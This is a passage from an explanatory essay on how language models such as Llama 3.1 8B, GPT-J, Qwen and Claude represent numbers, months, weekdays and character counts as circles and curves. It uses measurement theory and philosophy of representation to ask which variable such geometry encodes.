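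They also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the helix for the sum, which is described by nine numbers, reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

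A helix for *a* + *b* is much better evidence of a variable than a successful swap, because a table of answers would work without one. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The formulas require multiplication, and there are other ways to reach the same result. For example, if a network simply adds the points for 6 and 8, the sum lies at 252°, the angle for their average, 7. Doubling that angle gives 504°, equivalent to 144°. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a related method called the "pizza" algorithm.

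The helix also matters less for some other calculations. It did worse than nine principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and finding *x* in *x* − *a* = 0, so the models may use further structure for these tasks.

### Six months after August

If the models add days and months in the same way, one would expect circles with periods 7 and 12. But Llama 3.1 8B uses its ordinary addition mechanism to work out six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, a sum that Feucht and colleagues found in the model, and only then converts it into February.

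The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It was always right for sums up to 12, such as three months after June. It was right 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24, which pass December once, and 31% of the time for larger sums. Accuracy declined in the same way on questions about weekdays and 24-hour times. If the model answered by rotating around a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January, because a rotation has no start or end.

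Moving activations between tasks gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions to locate the part of the layer 18 activation that carries the answer. When they copied this part from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer February regardless of the question. Across a range of sums, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. It worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks.

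When they copied month activations into addition prompts instead, the model gave the underlying sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The extra hundred may appear because month questions never require the model to represent hundreds. The intervention never made any month's name more likely. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, copying the activation produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

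Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition prompts to find the Fourier features. In the month, weekday and hour tasks, the same probes found the sum on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the periods of ordinary decimal numbers. They then used these probes to steer the model from a sum of 7 to a sum of 6. They moved the activation to the angle for 6 on each relevant circle, and on average the model's answer changed from July to June.

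This steering needed a push of ten times the normal radius, and the results still varied between prompts. It worked well for seven months after January but mostly failed for three months after January. The researchers suggest that the circles at layer 18 don't fully override what later layers compute. Copying the whole learned subspace needed no amplification, so the subspace probably contains information about the sum that the circles lack.

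Most of the addition at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. This table gives the model's accuracy as a percentage, using offsets of up to one full cycle for the cyclic tasks:

| Task | Normal model | 28 neurons switched off | All other neurons in layer 18 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |

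The neurons fall into groups, each with its own period. In the group with period 5, each neuron's response repeats every five units, and its output lies mainly in the plane of the circle with period 5. The outputs of a group add up to an arrow pointing at the correct sum on the group's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only these two moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

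Some of the neurons also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other on the number to add. For example, one neuron's first reading is active for hours that are multiples of five, and its second is active when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on.

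One could describe that neuron as an entry in a small table of remainders, so multiplication alone doesn't prove that the model uses the geometry. But 28 neurons can't hold separate entries for the 10,000 sums in the addition task, and even the 25 pairs of remainders for period 5 share just six neurons. The neurons have to use the regular spacing of the numbers, so the circles for the sum meet the criterion for a variable in this computation.

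### What this changes about the weekday ring

Engels and colleagues intervened on the model's representation of the day or month at the point where the prompt mentions it, and Feucht and colleagues also found the ring at that point. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that reads the month from the ring and then adds with ordinary numbers. Feucht's results undermine the idea that the model does this arithmetic on the month ring itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring seems to act as twelve labels that the model converts to numbers.

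That conversion requires more than a weighted sum of the ring's two coordinates. Any such sum rises and falls once a year, but the conversion requires signals that repeat every two, five or ten months. The model must therefore identify individual months through a nonlinear step or use information stored outside the ring, and nobody has worked out how it does this.

Engels and colleagues also found a clear circle for the answer late in Mistral, after they subtracted the parts of the activation that depended on either input alone. They took this as a sign that the model might use a clock or pizza algorithm in its late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle for the answer reliably appears only several layers after the addition, so it looks more like a product of the conversion to months than the place where the addition happens. The conjecture was partly right, since Llama does add on circles,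 but in earlier layers and with different periods.

The correction may not apply to Mistral. In Feucht's results for offsets of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B made no mistakes on questions that stay within the year and missed about a third of those that pass December. The difference is much smaller in Engels and colleagues' list of Mistral's mistakes, which has errors on 6 of the 66 questions that stay within the year and 13 of the 78 that don't. In 17 of those 19 errors, the answer was one month too early. If Mistral used a table of unrelated entries, there would be no particular reason for its errors to be off by one, so it probably uses the order of the months somehow, or else misreads the number to add.

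The evidence is also weaker for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into addition prompts, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this "messy", but switching off the 28 neurons clearly harms weekday arithmetic.

Later work suggests that base-10 addition is well established in this model. Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on the month questions, which sharpened the existing circles with base-10 periods at layer 18 but not circles with other periods. The extra training was a good opportunity for a circle with period 12 to develop, if that were the natural way for this model to add months.

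Other models may depend much less on such circles. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) intervened on the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B. This recovered 84% of the effect of changing the whole learned subspace in Llama, but only 23% in Gemma.

### Comparing numbers along a line

A computation can also use the order of a variable's values while ignoring most of the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but the researchers could change the outcome by intervening along a single direction for each number.

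The model first stores each number's size along a direction at that number's own token. An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations:

*x* = *f*₁(*y*₁)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*y*₂)*v*₂.

Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and each *f* is a scale that largely preserves order but may stretch some parts of the range more than others. A straight line in the plane of *v*₁ and *v*₂ separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Moving the activation within this plane predictably changed the model's choice.

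The neurons compare the numbers in two stages. In layer 14, some respond only when the numbers fall within certain ranges, and others compare the numbers within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that covers the whole range. The researchers identified six important neurons in each layer, and holding all twelve at their original values greatly weakened the effect of interventions in the plane.

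The activations they moved did not fully identify a number. In one example, they copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, and the model answered 3, not 60. Later layers used the copied activations as a signal that the first number was larger, but the model took the number itself from the second prompt.

A straight line suits comparing two numbers better than it suits line breaking, for which Claude twists one curve to match another. To find the larger number, a network needs only the sign of the difference, which it can calculate from the numbers' positions on the line.

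With three numbers, Qwen again used one direction per number, and at the second and third numbers it also represented whether that number was the largest so far. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that these directions are necessary, because the model may have other ways to compute the answer. They also limit their conclusion to values with a natural order. Weekdays form a ring, which has no largest value, so this method can't work for them unless the model first treats one day as the start.

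### Order and identity

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, asked what the rest of the curve might be for. They trained a very small attention model to read 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, report the largest so far. This task requires the model to select the largest number and also name it.

Selection alone would favour placing the activations on a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. The model could not then name the numbers, because it names a number by finding which of 1,000 output vectors has the largest inner product with the activation. Every point on a ray has the same direction, so the same output vector would always have the largest inner product. The activations need a component in another direction to distinguish the numbers.

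The trained model had both. The first principal component of its number vectors explained 70% of their variance and rose almost steadily with the number. The remaining dimensions formed a curve, which contributed little to the comparison but allowed the model to name the right number. If *a* is a number's position along the first component and *r* is the remaining part of its vector, then attention from a number *q* favours the maximum *m* over another number *k* by an amount proportional to

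*a*ᵩ(*a*ₘ − *a*ₖ) + *r*ᵩ·(*r*ₘ − *r*ₖ),

where the subscript φ marks the values for *q*. The first term depends on order, and the comparison succeeds if this term is large enough to outweigh any interference from the second.

The researchers then copied one part of the vector at a time from a larger number. Suppose the sequence contains 300 and later 500, and they replace part of the vector for 300 with the corresponding part from 700. If they copy only the order part, the model should keep reporting 300 after it reaches 500, because 300 is now ranked as if it were 700. If they copy only the remaining part, the model should report 700 at first and then switch to 500, because the vector now identifies the number as 700 but still ranks it as 300.

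Both effects appeared, to different degrees:

| Part copied from the larger number | Order transferred | Identity transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Order component | 40% | under 1% |
| Remaining component | under 3% | 92% |

Copying the whole vector transferred both almost perfectly. The two components are therefore largely separate, although 40% is far from complete control over order. The order patch failed most often when the numbers were close together, where the model's attention is also less sharp.

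A linear probe can be accurate even when its direction is not the one the model uses. In this model, a probe predicted the number with an R² of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction that controlled comparison.

The paper contrasts a "crystal-like" view, on which interventions have to preserve the whole manifold, with a "clay-like" view, on which different computations use different parts of it. It shows that the clay-like arrangement can arise in training. But the model it studied has only one layer and a fixed, unusually simple attention mechanism, so the result doesn't show that different computations in Qwen use different parts of its number curve.

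The curve in the remaining component may also have more shape than the task requires. To name a number, the model must give the right output vector the highest score, which doesn't require the numbers to form a smooth curve. A similar curve appeared when the researchers changed the output step so that the model could have named numbers arranged along a ray. Patterns in the data can produce a curve whether or not a later computation uses it, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year.

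### Whether the feature depends on the reader

The small model uses the same number vectors as a variable when it compares them and as labels when it names the result. If a feature is whatever a later step uses, then what counts as a feature depends on the step.

Engels and colleagues considered a definition of this kind. For a given set of prompts and way of scoring the output, they looked for a part of the activation that could be swapped with the same effect as swapping all of it. A multidimensional part would count as a single unit if it couldn't be divided into smaller parts that have the same effect. This definition requires a particular task, which makes it unsuitable for finding features nobody has thought of, so they preferred a purely statistical one.

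Features defined by the later steps that read them are not arbitrary, because the network's weights determine what each step depends on, and this can be found by experiment. The feature can also stay the same across these steps if it is identified with the encoded variable. In the running-maximum model, comparison uses a number's rank and naming uses the same number's identity, so the variable can be described as one feature with two uses. That description is harder to justify if the feature is the manifold, because neither step needs the whole shape.

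## Whether the activations encode a quantity

A network needs only the order of two numbers to find the larger one. Breaking a line of text requires the difference between the line's width and the character count, and addition requires sums. Measurement theory distinguishes these requirements precisely. Physicists and psychologists developed it to explain how numbers can represent lengths, temperatures or the loudness of sounds, but researchers can also use it to test how much of a quantity's structure a set of activations represents.

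### Four kinds of scale

A scale uses relations among numbers to stand for relations among objects. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the objects and their observed relations an empirical structure. With rods, for example, people can lay two side by side to see which is longer, or join two end to end. A scale for length is a function *f* that gives each rod a positive number and preserves both relations:

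- *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as long as *b*;
- *f*(*a* joined to *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

A representation theorem gives conditions under which such a function exists. For rods, one condition is that joining *a* to *b* gives the same length as joining *b* to *a*. Another is that enough copies of a short rod, joined together, will be longer than any other rod. A uniqueness theorem then specifies how such functions can differ. For length, they can differ only in their unit, as inches and centimetres do.

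Many of these theorems go back to a 1901 paper by Otto Hölder, which Michell and Ernst (1996) translated in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Hölder listed seven axioms, including that any two magnitudes have a sum and that the sum is greater than either. He proved that the ratio of any two magnitudes is a positive real number. In 1971, Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky derived most of their representation theorems from Hölder's result. They defined measurement as constructing maps from empirical structures to numerical ones, according to *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

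The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types, each of which also preserves everything in the rows above it:

| Scale | What it preserves | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one replacement | football players' numbers |
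| Ordinal | greater and less | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | equal differences | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | equal ratios | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* positive | length |

Stevens also suggested a practical test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, it isn't an interval scale. If it still does after someone swaps any two values, it is only nominal.

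### Treating the activations as the scale

Scientists normally start with an unfamiliar property and ask whether numbers can represent it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies measurement theory in this direction, to measurements of AI systems. For character counts the problem is reversed, because we already know how to order and add them but don't know whether the activations have matching relations. The counts therefore take the place of the rods, and the activations that of the numbers.

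This reversal makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a model gives each number from 1 to 100 its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A researcher could define one activation as "beyond" another whenever it stands for a larger number, and the activations would then preserve order by definition. Differences and sums could be defined the same way. The test is informative only if the relation among the activations comes from something other than the numbers they stand for, such as their geometry or the way later layers use them.

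For numbers, the geometric versions of the tests are as follows.

- **Order.** Positions along some direction should rise with the number. Distances alone aren't enough, because they stay the same if the whole line runs backwards. They can show that 5 lies between 3 and 9, but not which end is greater.
- **Equal differences.** The activations for 10 and 20 should be as far apart as those for 80 and 90.
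- **Addition.** One fixed operation should turn the activations for any two numbers into the activation for their sum. Ordinary vector addition does this only if the activation for *n* is *n* times the activation for 1, which puts all the numbers on a ray from the origin. On a circle, adding angles gives the sum, apart from whole turns.

Definitions of representation also differ in how much they require. Modell counts any one-to-one map from a concept's values to activations as a representation of that concept. In Stevens's terms, this is only a nominal scale. If the map is also continuous, nearby values have nearby activations, but the spacing of the activations still need not match the spacing of the values.

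### The week has no greater and less

Days of the week don't fit any row of Stevens's table well. Every day has a next day, but no day is greater than another. If each day were less than the next, going once around the week would make Monday less than itself. Choosing a first day avoids this, but the choice is a convention. Hölder's axiom about sums fails too, because adding seven days to Monday gives Monday. *Periodic extensive measurement* (Luce, 1971) treats periodic quantities separately.

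Of the 5,040 ways to place the seven days on the corners of a heptagon, only 14 keep every pair of neighbouring days adjacent. These are the seven rotations of calendar order and their mirror images. All 14 have the same distances between days, so even a ring with perfect distances doesn't determine which corner is Monday or which direction is forward in time. To compute "the next day", a network also needs an operation that moves every day one step in the same direction.

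Suppose one linear map takes each day to the next. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) uses the result that any continuous linear action of a circle consists of parts that stay fixed and parts that rotate. On the flat heptagon, the map is a rotation by 51.4°. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday determine this map, and it correctly predicts the other five steps.

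A linear map can also move seven perpendicular vectors to their successors, but two of those steps don't determine the others. A map that fits all seven days is therefore not evidence of a cycle, but one that predicts steps left out of the fit would be. The ring that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B nearly passes this test. Its neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart, so a rotation by 51.4° would miss the next day by less than 9°. This geometry doesn't show that Llama computes by rotation, though, and the model seems to do weekday arithmetic by converting the days to ordinary numbers.

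### Years along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances in the activations with distances in the model's outputs. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* instead compares distances in the activations with distances between the values, such as the number of years between two dates. The paper assumes that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their activations is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of the squared distance *d*² between the values.

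A theorem about the whole curve follows. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. When *d* is small, *c* is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², where *g*′(0) is negative, so the distance between the activations is about

√(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*.

A long path along the curve is made of many such short steps, so its length is the same multiple of the distance between the values at its ends. Straight-line distances between points on the curve need not be proportional to the distances between values. If the assumption holds, equal differences between values correspond to equal lengths of curve, as an interval scale requires.

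The paper tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position. However, equal differences in years did not correspond to equal distances along the curve, because recent years were further apart. The fit was much better when the paper replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

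For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model, ordinary calendar distance worked well, with a correlation of 0.97. Support for colours was weaker. In both cases, the paper first had to reduce the embeddings to a few principal components, and it found further structure in the components it left out.

The correlation of 0.99 for years is weaker evidence than it seems, because any unbroken curve has equal spacing on some scale, such as length along the curve. The logarithm is more than an arbitrary fit, since it is a simple formula with a sensible constant, but it was chosen after equal spacing had failed. GPT-2 may represent how long ago a year was rather than the year itself. To support that reading, researchers would need to show that the same scale predicts how the model uses the years.

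### Compressed number lines

Several studies have found similar compression for numbers. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested order and spacing separately. They gave six models prompts that set numbers equal to themselves, projected the activations onto one dimension, and measured whether the numbers stayed in order. To measure spacing, they averaged the positions of numbers near successive powers of ten and fitted β, the ratio of each gap between these averages to the gap before it. If the scale is linear, β is 10, because the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000. If it is logarithmic, all the gaps are equal and β is 1.

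They projected the activations in two ways, with PCA and with a supervised method that looks for directions that predict the numbers. As a control, they used random strings of letters with matching lengths in tokens:

| Model | Order, numbers (PCA) | Order, letters (PCA) | β for numbers (PCA) | β for numbers (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
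| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Most of the models keep numbers in order, but Pythia and Mistral order letter strings almost as well, so length may explain much of that order. The spacing also depends on the method. Mistral's numbers look logarithmic with PCA, while the supervised estimate is above 10, with a very large margin of error. An activation with thousands of dimensions can contain one direction with equal spacing and another with compressed spacing, so the numbers may have no single spacing independent of what reads them.

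Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between activations using all the dimensions at once. The study covered 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. In the later half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than equal spacing at every layer for all three quantities. Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would give similar correlations, so the result doesn't show that the models store a logarithm. Claude's representation of the character count seems more mildly compressed, with dictionary entries that cover wider ranges later in the line.

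The durations and lengths failed a more basic test. Even a nominal scale has to give equal things the same value, but "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had clearly different activations. Activations were more alike for expressions in the same unit than for equal amounts in different units. When Cacioli asked the models which of two durations or lengths was greater, they did no better than guessing. The study didn't repeat this test with a single unit, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the amounts. Even so, activations can form a tidy logarithmic pattern without giving the model a common scale for duration.

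### Brackets, indentation and tables

Smaller whole numbers, such as the depth of nested brackets, should be easier to represent in order. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for ordered curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They studied bracket depth, Python indentation, a token's row and column in a table, and the size of numbers in web text, rounded down to a power of ten.

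For bracket depth and table columns, a single principal component explained more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components, and table rows needed between one and four. The size of numbers needed four or five, and the plot showed no clear order. A linear probe could partly predict number size, but none of the leading SAE entries for it rose or fell steadily with size. The studies that found compressed number lines used prompts that presented numbers or amounts more uniformly than web text, where numbers are often years, prices or labels. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the results.

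The high share of variance in one component is not evidence that bracket depth is encoded on an ordinal scale, because a single property, being outside all brackets, would also produce it. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical in direction, and only depth 0 stands apart. A probe identified the exact depth in at least 99% of its training examples but only 53% to 57% of new ones, where guessing would give 9%. The small differences between depths may still encode some order, since one SAE entry in this model rises steadily with depth and another peaks at the greatest depth.

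Bassi and Tomar also checked how attention heads transform the averages. In Qwen3 4B, the heads that rearranged the indentation levels most still kept them roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For the size of numbers, the correlations were at most 0.23. When they swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values, the probes became much less accurate, while swapping random directions usually had almost no effect. They did not test whether any of this changed what the models wrote.

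### Relations that the network responds to

A pattern in the distances between activations shows that the activations carry information about the order or spacing of values. This meets the weakest definition of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), which includes any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not it influences behaviour. But if the question is what the network encodes for its own computations, a relation among activations should count only if later layers are sensitive to it.

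In Cacioli's results, the strength of the logarithmic pattern was a poor guide to where Llama 3 8B used it. At layer 5, moving an activation along the direction for magnitude changed the probability of the model's answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. The evidence is limited, because the effect was small and many directions in 4,096 dimensions would fit 26 numbers perfectly. Later layers might also use magnitude in a nonlinear way that moving along one direction doesn't reveal.

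Modell found a stronger effect by steering Llama 2 7B along its curve for release years. Steering could make the model complete a prompt about a song, film or book with a chosen year, so position on the curve influences which year the model outputs. The experiment didn't test for equal differences, which would require checking whether moving the same distance along the curve shifts the answer by the same number of years from 1960 as from 1990.

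Researchers can test whether differences are equal without relying on distances between activations. In 1964, Luce and John Tukey showed how to measure two quantities through their joint effect on a third, such as the effect of temperature and pressure on the volume of a gas. Researchers could apply this method to line breaking. Suppose that raising the character count from 40 to 45 while widening the line from 50 to 55 leaves the probability of a line break unchanged. If the same widening also cancels the effect of raising the count from 45 to 50, then the model treats the two steps as equal, however far apart the activations are.

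Existing results suggest that some computations use more than order. Claude's boundary heads compare the count with the line width at many widths, so they respond at least roughly to the difference between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of neurons produces sums on circles with periods such as 5 and 10. These circles preserve addition but not order, since on the circle with period 10, the number 10 is next to 9 but at the same point as 0. Each of Stevens's types builds on the one before, but a network can  keep sums and order in separate parts of an activation. Hindupur, Fel and Ba found such a separate component for order in their small model.

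### Whether a variable has to be a quantity

Measurement theorists have long disagreed about how much structure measurement needs. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that classifying and ordering things don't justify the use of numbers, while Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning them. Michell (2004) holds in *History and Philosophy of Measurement* that measurement means estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. On this view, a property must already be a quantity to be measured, and assigning numbers to it can't make it one.

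Character counts and years satisfy Michell's requirement, but it is much less clear whether emotions or political views do. Researchers could score texts for political bias from 1 to 7 and find that the activations for successive scores are equally spaced. The activations would match the researchers' scale, but this wouldn't show that the bias itself comes in equal steps. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* acknowledges a version of this problem, since its method needs a reasonable guess about the distances between values, and for emotions there may be no such guess.

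However, a variable doesn't have to be a quantity. At the nominal level, where values differ but have no order, a variable and a set of mutually exclusive properties describe the activations equally well. If a later step depends on which value is greater or which comes next, a list of properties omits information the computation needs. A defender of the discrete view can add those relations to the list, but the result is hard to distinguish from a variable. If GPT-2 uses the order of the years, the year is still a variable, even though equal differences in years don't have equal lengths on the curve.

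Whether the activations encode a quantity can also change during a single run. In Llama's month arithmetic, the ring seems to be only a nominal scale, but the addition that follows depends on relations among the numbers.

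## Which variable a curve encodes

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the line of text has reached 42 characters, and the activation in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies near the matching point on the curve. Because the line is 50 characters wide, the same point also corresponds to 8 characters remaining. It also corresponds to a natural logarithm of the character count of 3.74 and, since a token has about four characters on average, to roughly ten tokens since the last line break. A researcher could label the curve with any of these quantities and find the points in order, or very nearly, so showing that a curve encodes some variable doesn't establish which one.

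### Relabelled variables and correlated variables

The count and its logarithm determine each other. Whenever there are 42 characters on the line, the logarithm is 3.74, so no choice of text can provide evidence that a curve encodes one rather than the other. The same is true of a variable that numbers the counts in a scrambled order, as long as each count has its own number.

Character count and token count tend to rise together, so a good fit on ordinary text can't show which one the curve encodes. A few lines with unusually short or long tokens could, because ten short tokens might take up 25 characters and ten long ones 70.

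Whether two labels name the same variable depends on which inputs we consider. If every line is 50 characters wide, the number of characters left in a line is a relabelling of the count so far, because it is always 50 minus the count. If widths vary, it is a different variable, because a line with 42 characters so far might have 8 left or 58. The same applies to GPT-2's curve of years. "The year" and "years before 2019" are relabellings of each other, but "years before this text was written" is a different variable when texts have different dates, because 1940 is 10 years before a text from 1950 and 79 years before one from 2019.

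### Grue, gavagai, Newman and the disjunction problem

Four well-known problems in philosophy resemble this one, and they are easy to run together.

Nelson Goodman (1955) invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. For the character count, a grue-like label would be "the count up to 150, and half the count after that". This label fits every line in Gurnee and colleagues' test set, where no line is wider than 150 characters. Longer lines would distinguish it from the ordinary count, so the problem is how to extend a pattern to new cases.

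W. V. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one always means pointing at the others. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The count and its logarithm present the same problem. More data wouldn't show which of them the curve encodes, and there is probably nothing left to find out.

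In 1928, M. H. A. Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, any collection of things has any structure you like under some relation, provided there are enough of them. So claiming that seven activations "have the structure of the week" tells us almost nothing, because seven points scattered at random also have it if we can define "next" however we like. The claim becomes informative once we fix the relation beforehand, for instance as distance between activations.

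Some philosophers answer Newman's objection by counting only natural relations, though William Demopoulos objects that theories also make significant claims about unnatural ones. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* points out that on another reading of Russell, we know how the relations are structured and lack only the identity of the things they relate. That knowledge is far from trivial, and it is close to what we know about a weekday ring whose corners have no names. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis draws on Quine to suggest that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for.

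The disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous, is about error. Suppose a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse or sees a cow on a dark night. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never wrong. Claude's counting heads raise the same difficulty when the string "@@" disrupts them. We can say either that the model then misrepresents the count or that it correctly represents some odd quantity that equals the count except near "@@". The second description fits the activations better because it includes the mistakes.

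### What the curve is for

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, notes that psychologists can disagree about what a mind represents even when they agree about what it responds to and how it behaves. One of his examples is whether infants represent other people's beliefs or merely track their behaviour.

Shea's own answer appeals to function. Roughly, an outcome is a system's function if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and if some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised it. An internal state then represents the condition whose correlation with that state best explains how the system achieves the outcome. (Some states represent through a correspondence between whole structures instead, as a map does.)

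Claude's curve helps it put line breaks in the right place, which training rewarded. Token count is a poor candidate for the variable the curve encodes, because lines in the test end after a fixed number of characters. A correlation with token count wouldn't explain why Claude also succeeds when the words are unusually long. The counting heads also correct their estimate for unusually long or short tokens, which would be pointless if the curve encoded token count.

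We can also rule out the odd quantity that includes the "@@" mistakes. Restarting the count at "@@" may help in files that record changes to code, but in ordinary prose it only makes the prediction worse. It therefore can't explain the model's success there, and we can call it an error.

Printed width is a more serious alternative to character count. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could try to infer whether a document used a font with letters of different widths, and then count pixels instead of characters. In such a font, "mmm" takes up more room than "iii". If much of the training text had come from documents of that kind, printed width might explain Claude's success on them better than character count does. So on Shea's account, what the curve represents depends partly on what the training data were like, which we can't tell from the activations alone.

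The appeal to function can't choose between the count and its logarithm, because anything that one explains, the other explains as well.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, put the point about error more formally. They require that a representation carry information about a property, that the system use this information, and that the representation could be wrong. Suppose a simple algorithm describes a network except on one input, where the network gives the wrong answer. We could revise the algorithm to copy the mistake. The revised version would fit the network better, but nothing would then count as a mistake. To talk of error, we sometimes have to prefer a simpler and less accurate description, so the choice of variable depends partly on what makes a good explanation.

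### Inputs that separate the rivals

Most disputes about correlated variables are easier to settle than this suggests. Researchers need inputs on which the candidates come apart:

| Rival variables | Why they are hard to separate | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Character count or characters left | all lines have the same width | lines of several widths |
| Character count or token count | tokens have a typical length | lines of very short or very long tokens |
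| Character count or printed width | all letters are equally wide | text wrapped in a font with uneven letters |
| Year or musical era | styles change over the decades | a 1995 song in the style of 1965 |
| Month name or month number | each name has one number | a task with numbers but no months |
| Character count or its logarithm | they agree on every input | nothing |

Gurnee and colleagues had little success with probes and patching early on. They later said they had been training probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token's position and the line width. A probe may well predict such a combination from an activation that contains both quantities, so a good score would not have alerted them to the problem.

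The researchers' later test set wraps the same prose at many widths, so a given word falls at different character counts, and a given count leaves different amounts of room on the line. On these texts, the researchers could distinguish the entries for the character count, the line width and the characters remaining. The entries that detect the approaching end of the line appear about a third of the way through the model.

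Interventions can rule out more candidate variables, but only if researchers choose carefully which activations to copy. To change the character count from 42 to another number, Gurnee and colleagues added the average activation for all tokens at the new count. Tokens at a count of 80 tend to come about twenty tokens into the line, so this average also carries information about the usual number of tokens. The intervention therefore shows that the model uses the character count or something correlated with it. A more precise test would copy activations between two lines with equal numbers of characters but different numbers of tokens. If later layers use the character count, the line breaks should not move.

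A month's name could not be separated from its number using ordinary calendar text. Feucht and colleagues separated the two by moving the activation for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, where the model answered 14, which is not the number of any month.

### A sphere or a flat map of the sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich's night-sky study of July 2026 is the most careful attempt so far to rule out a rival explanation for a curved shape. In six of the seven models they tested, the sphere explained at best 65% to 85% of the variance in the positions of held-out objects, depending on the model, and the lowest median errors were 12° to 21°.

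These scores would mean less if the models really stored a flat map. Astronomers record positions by declination δ, which is like latitude, and right ascension α, which is like longitude and runs from 0° to 360°. A model might have picked up these two numbers from star catalogues. On a sphere, the same position has three coordinates:

*x* = sin δ, *y* = cos δ sin α, *z* = cos δ cos α.

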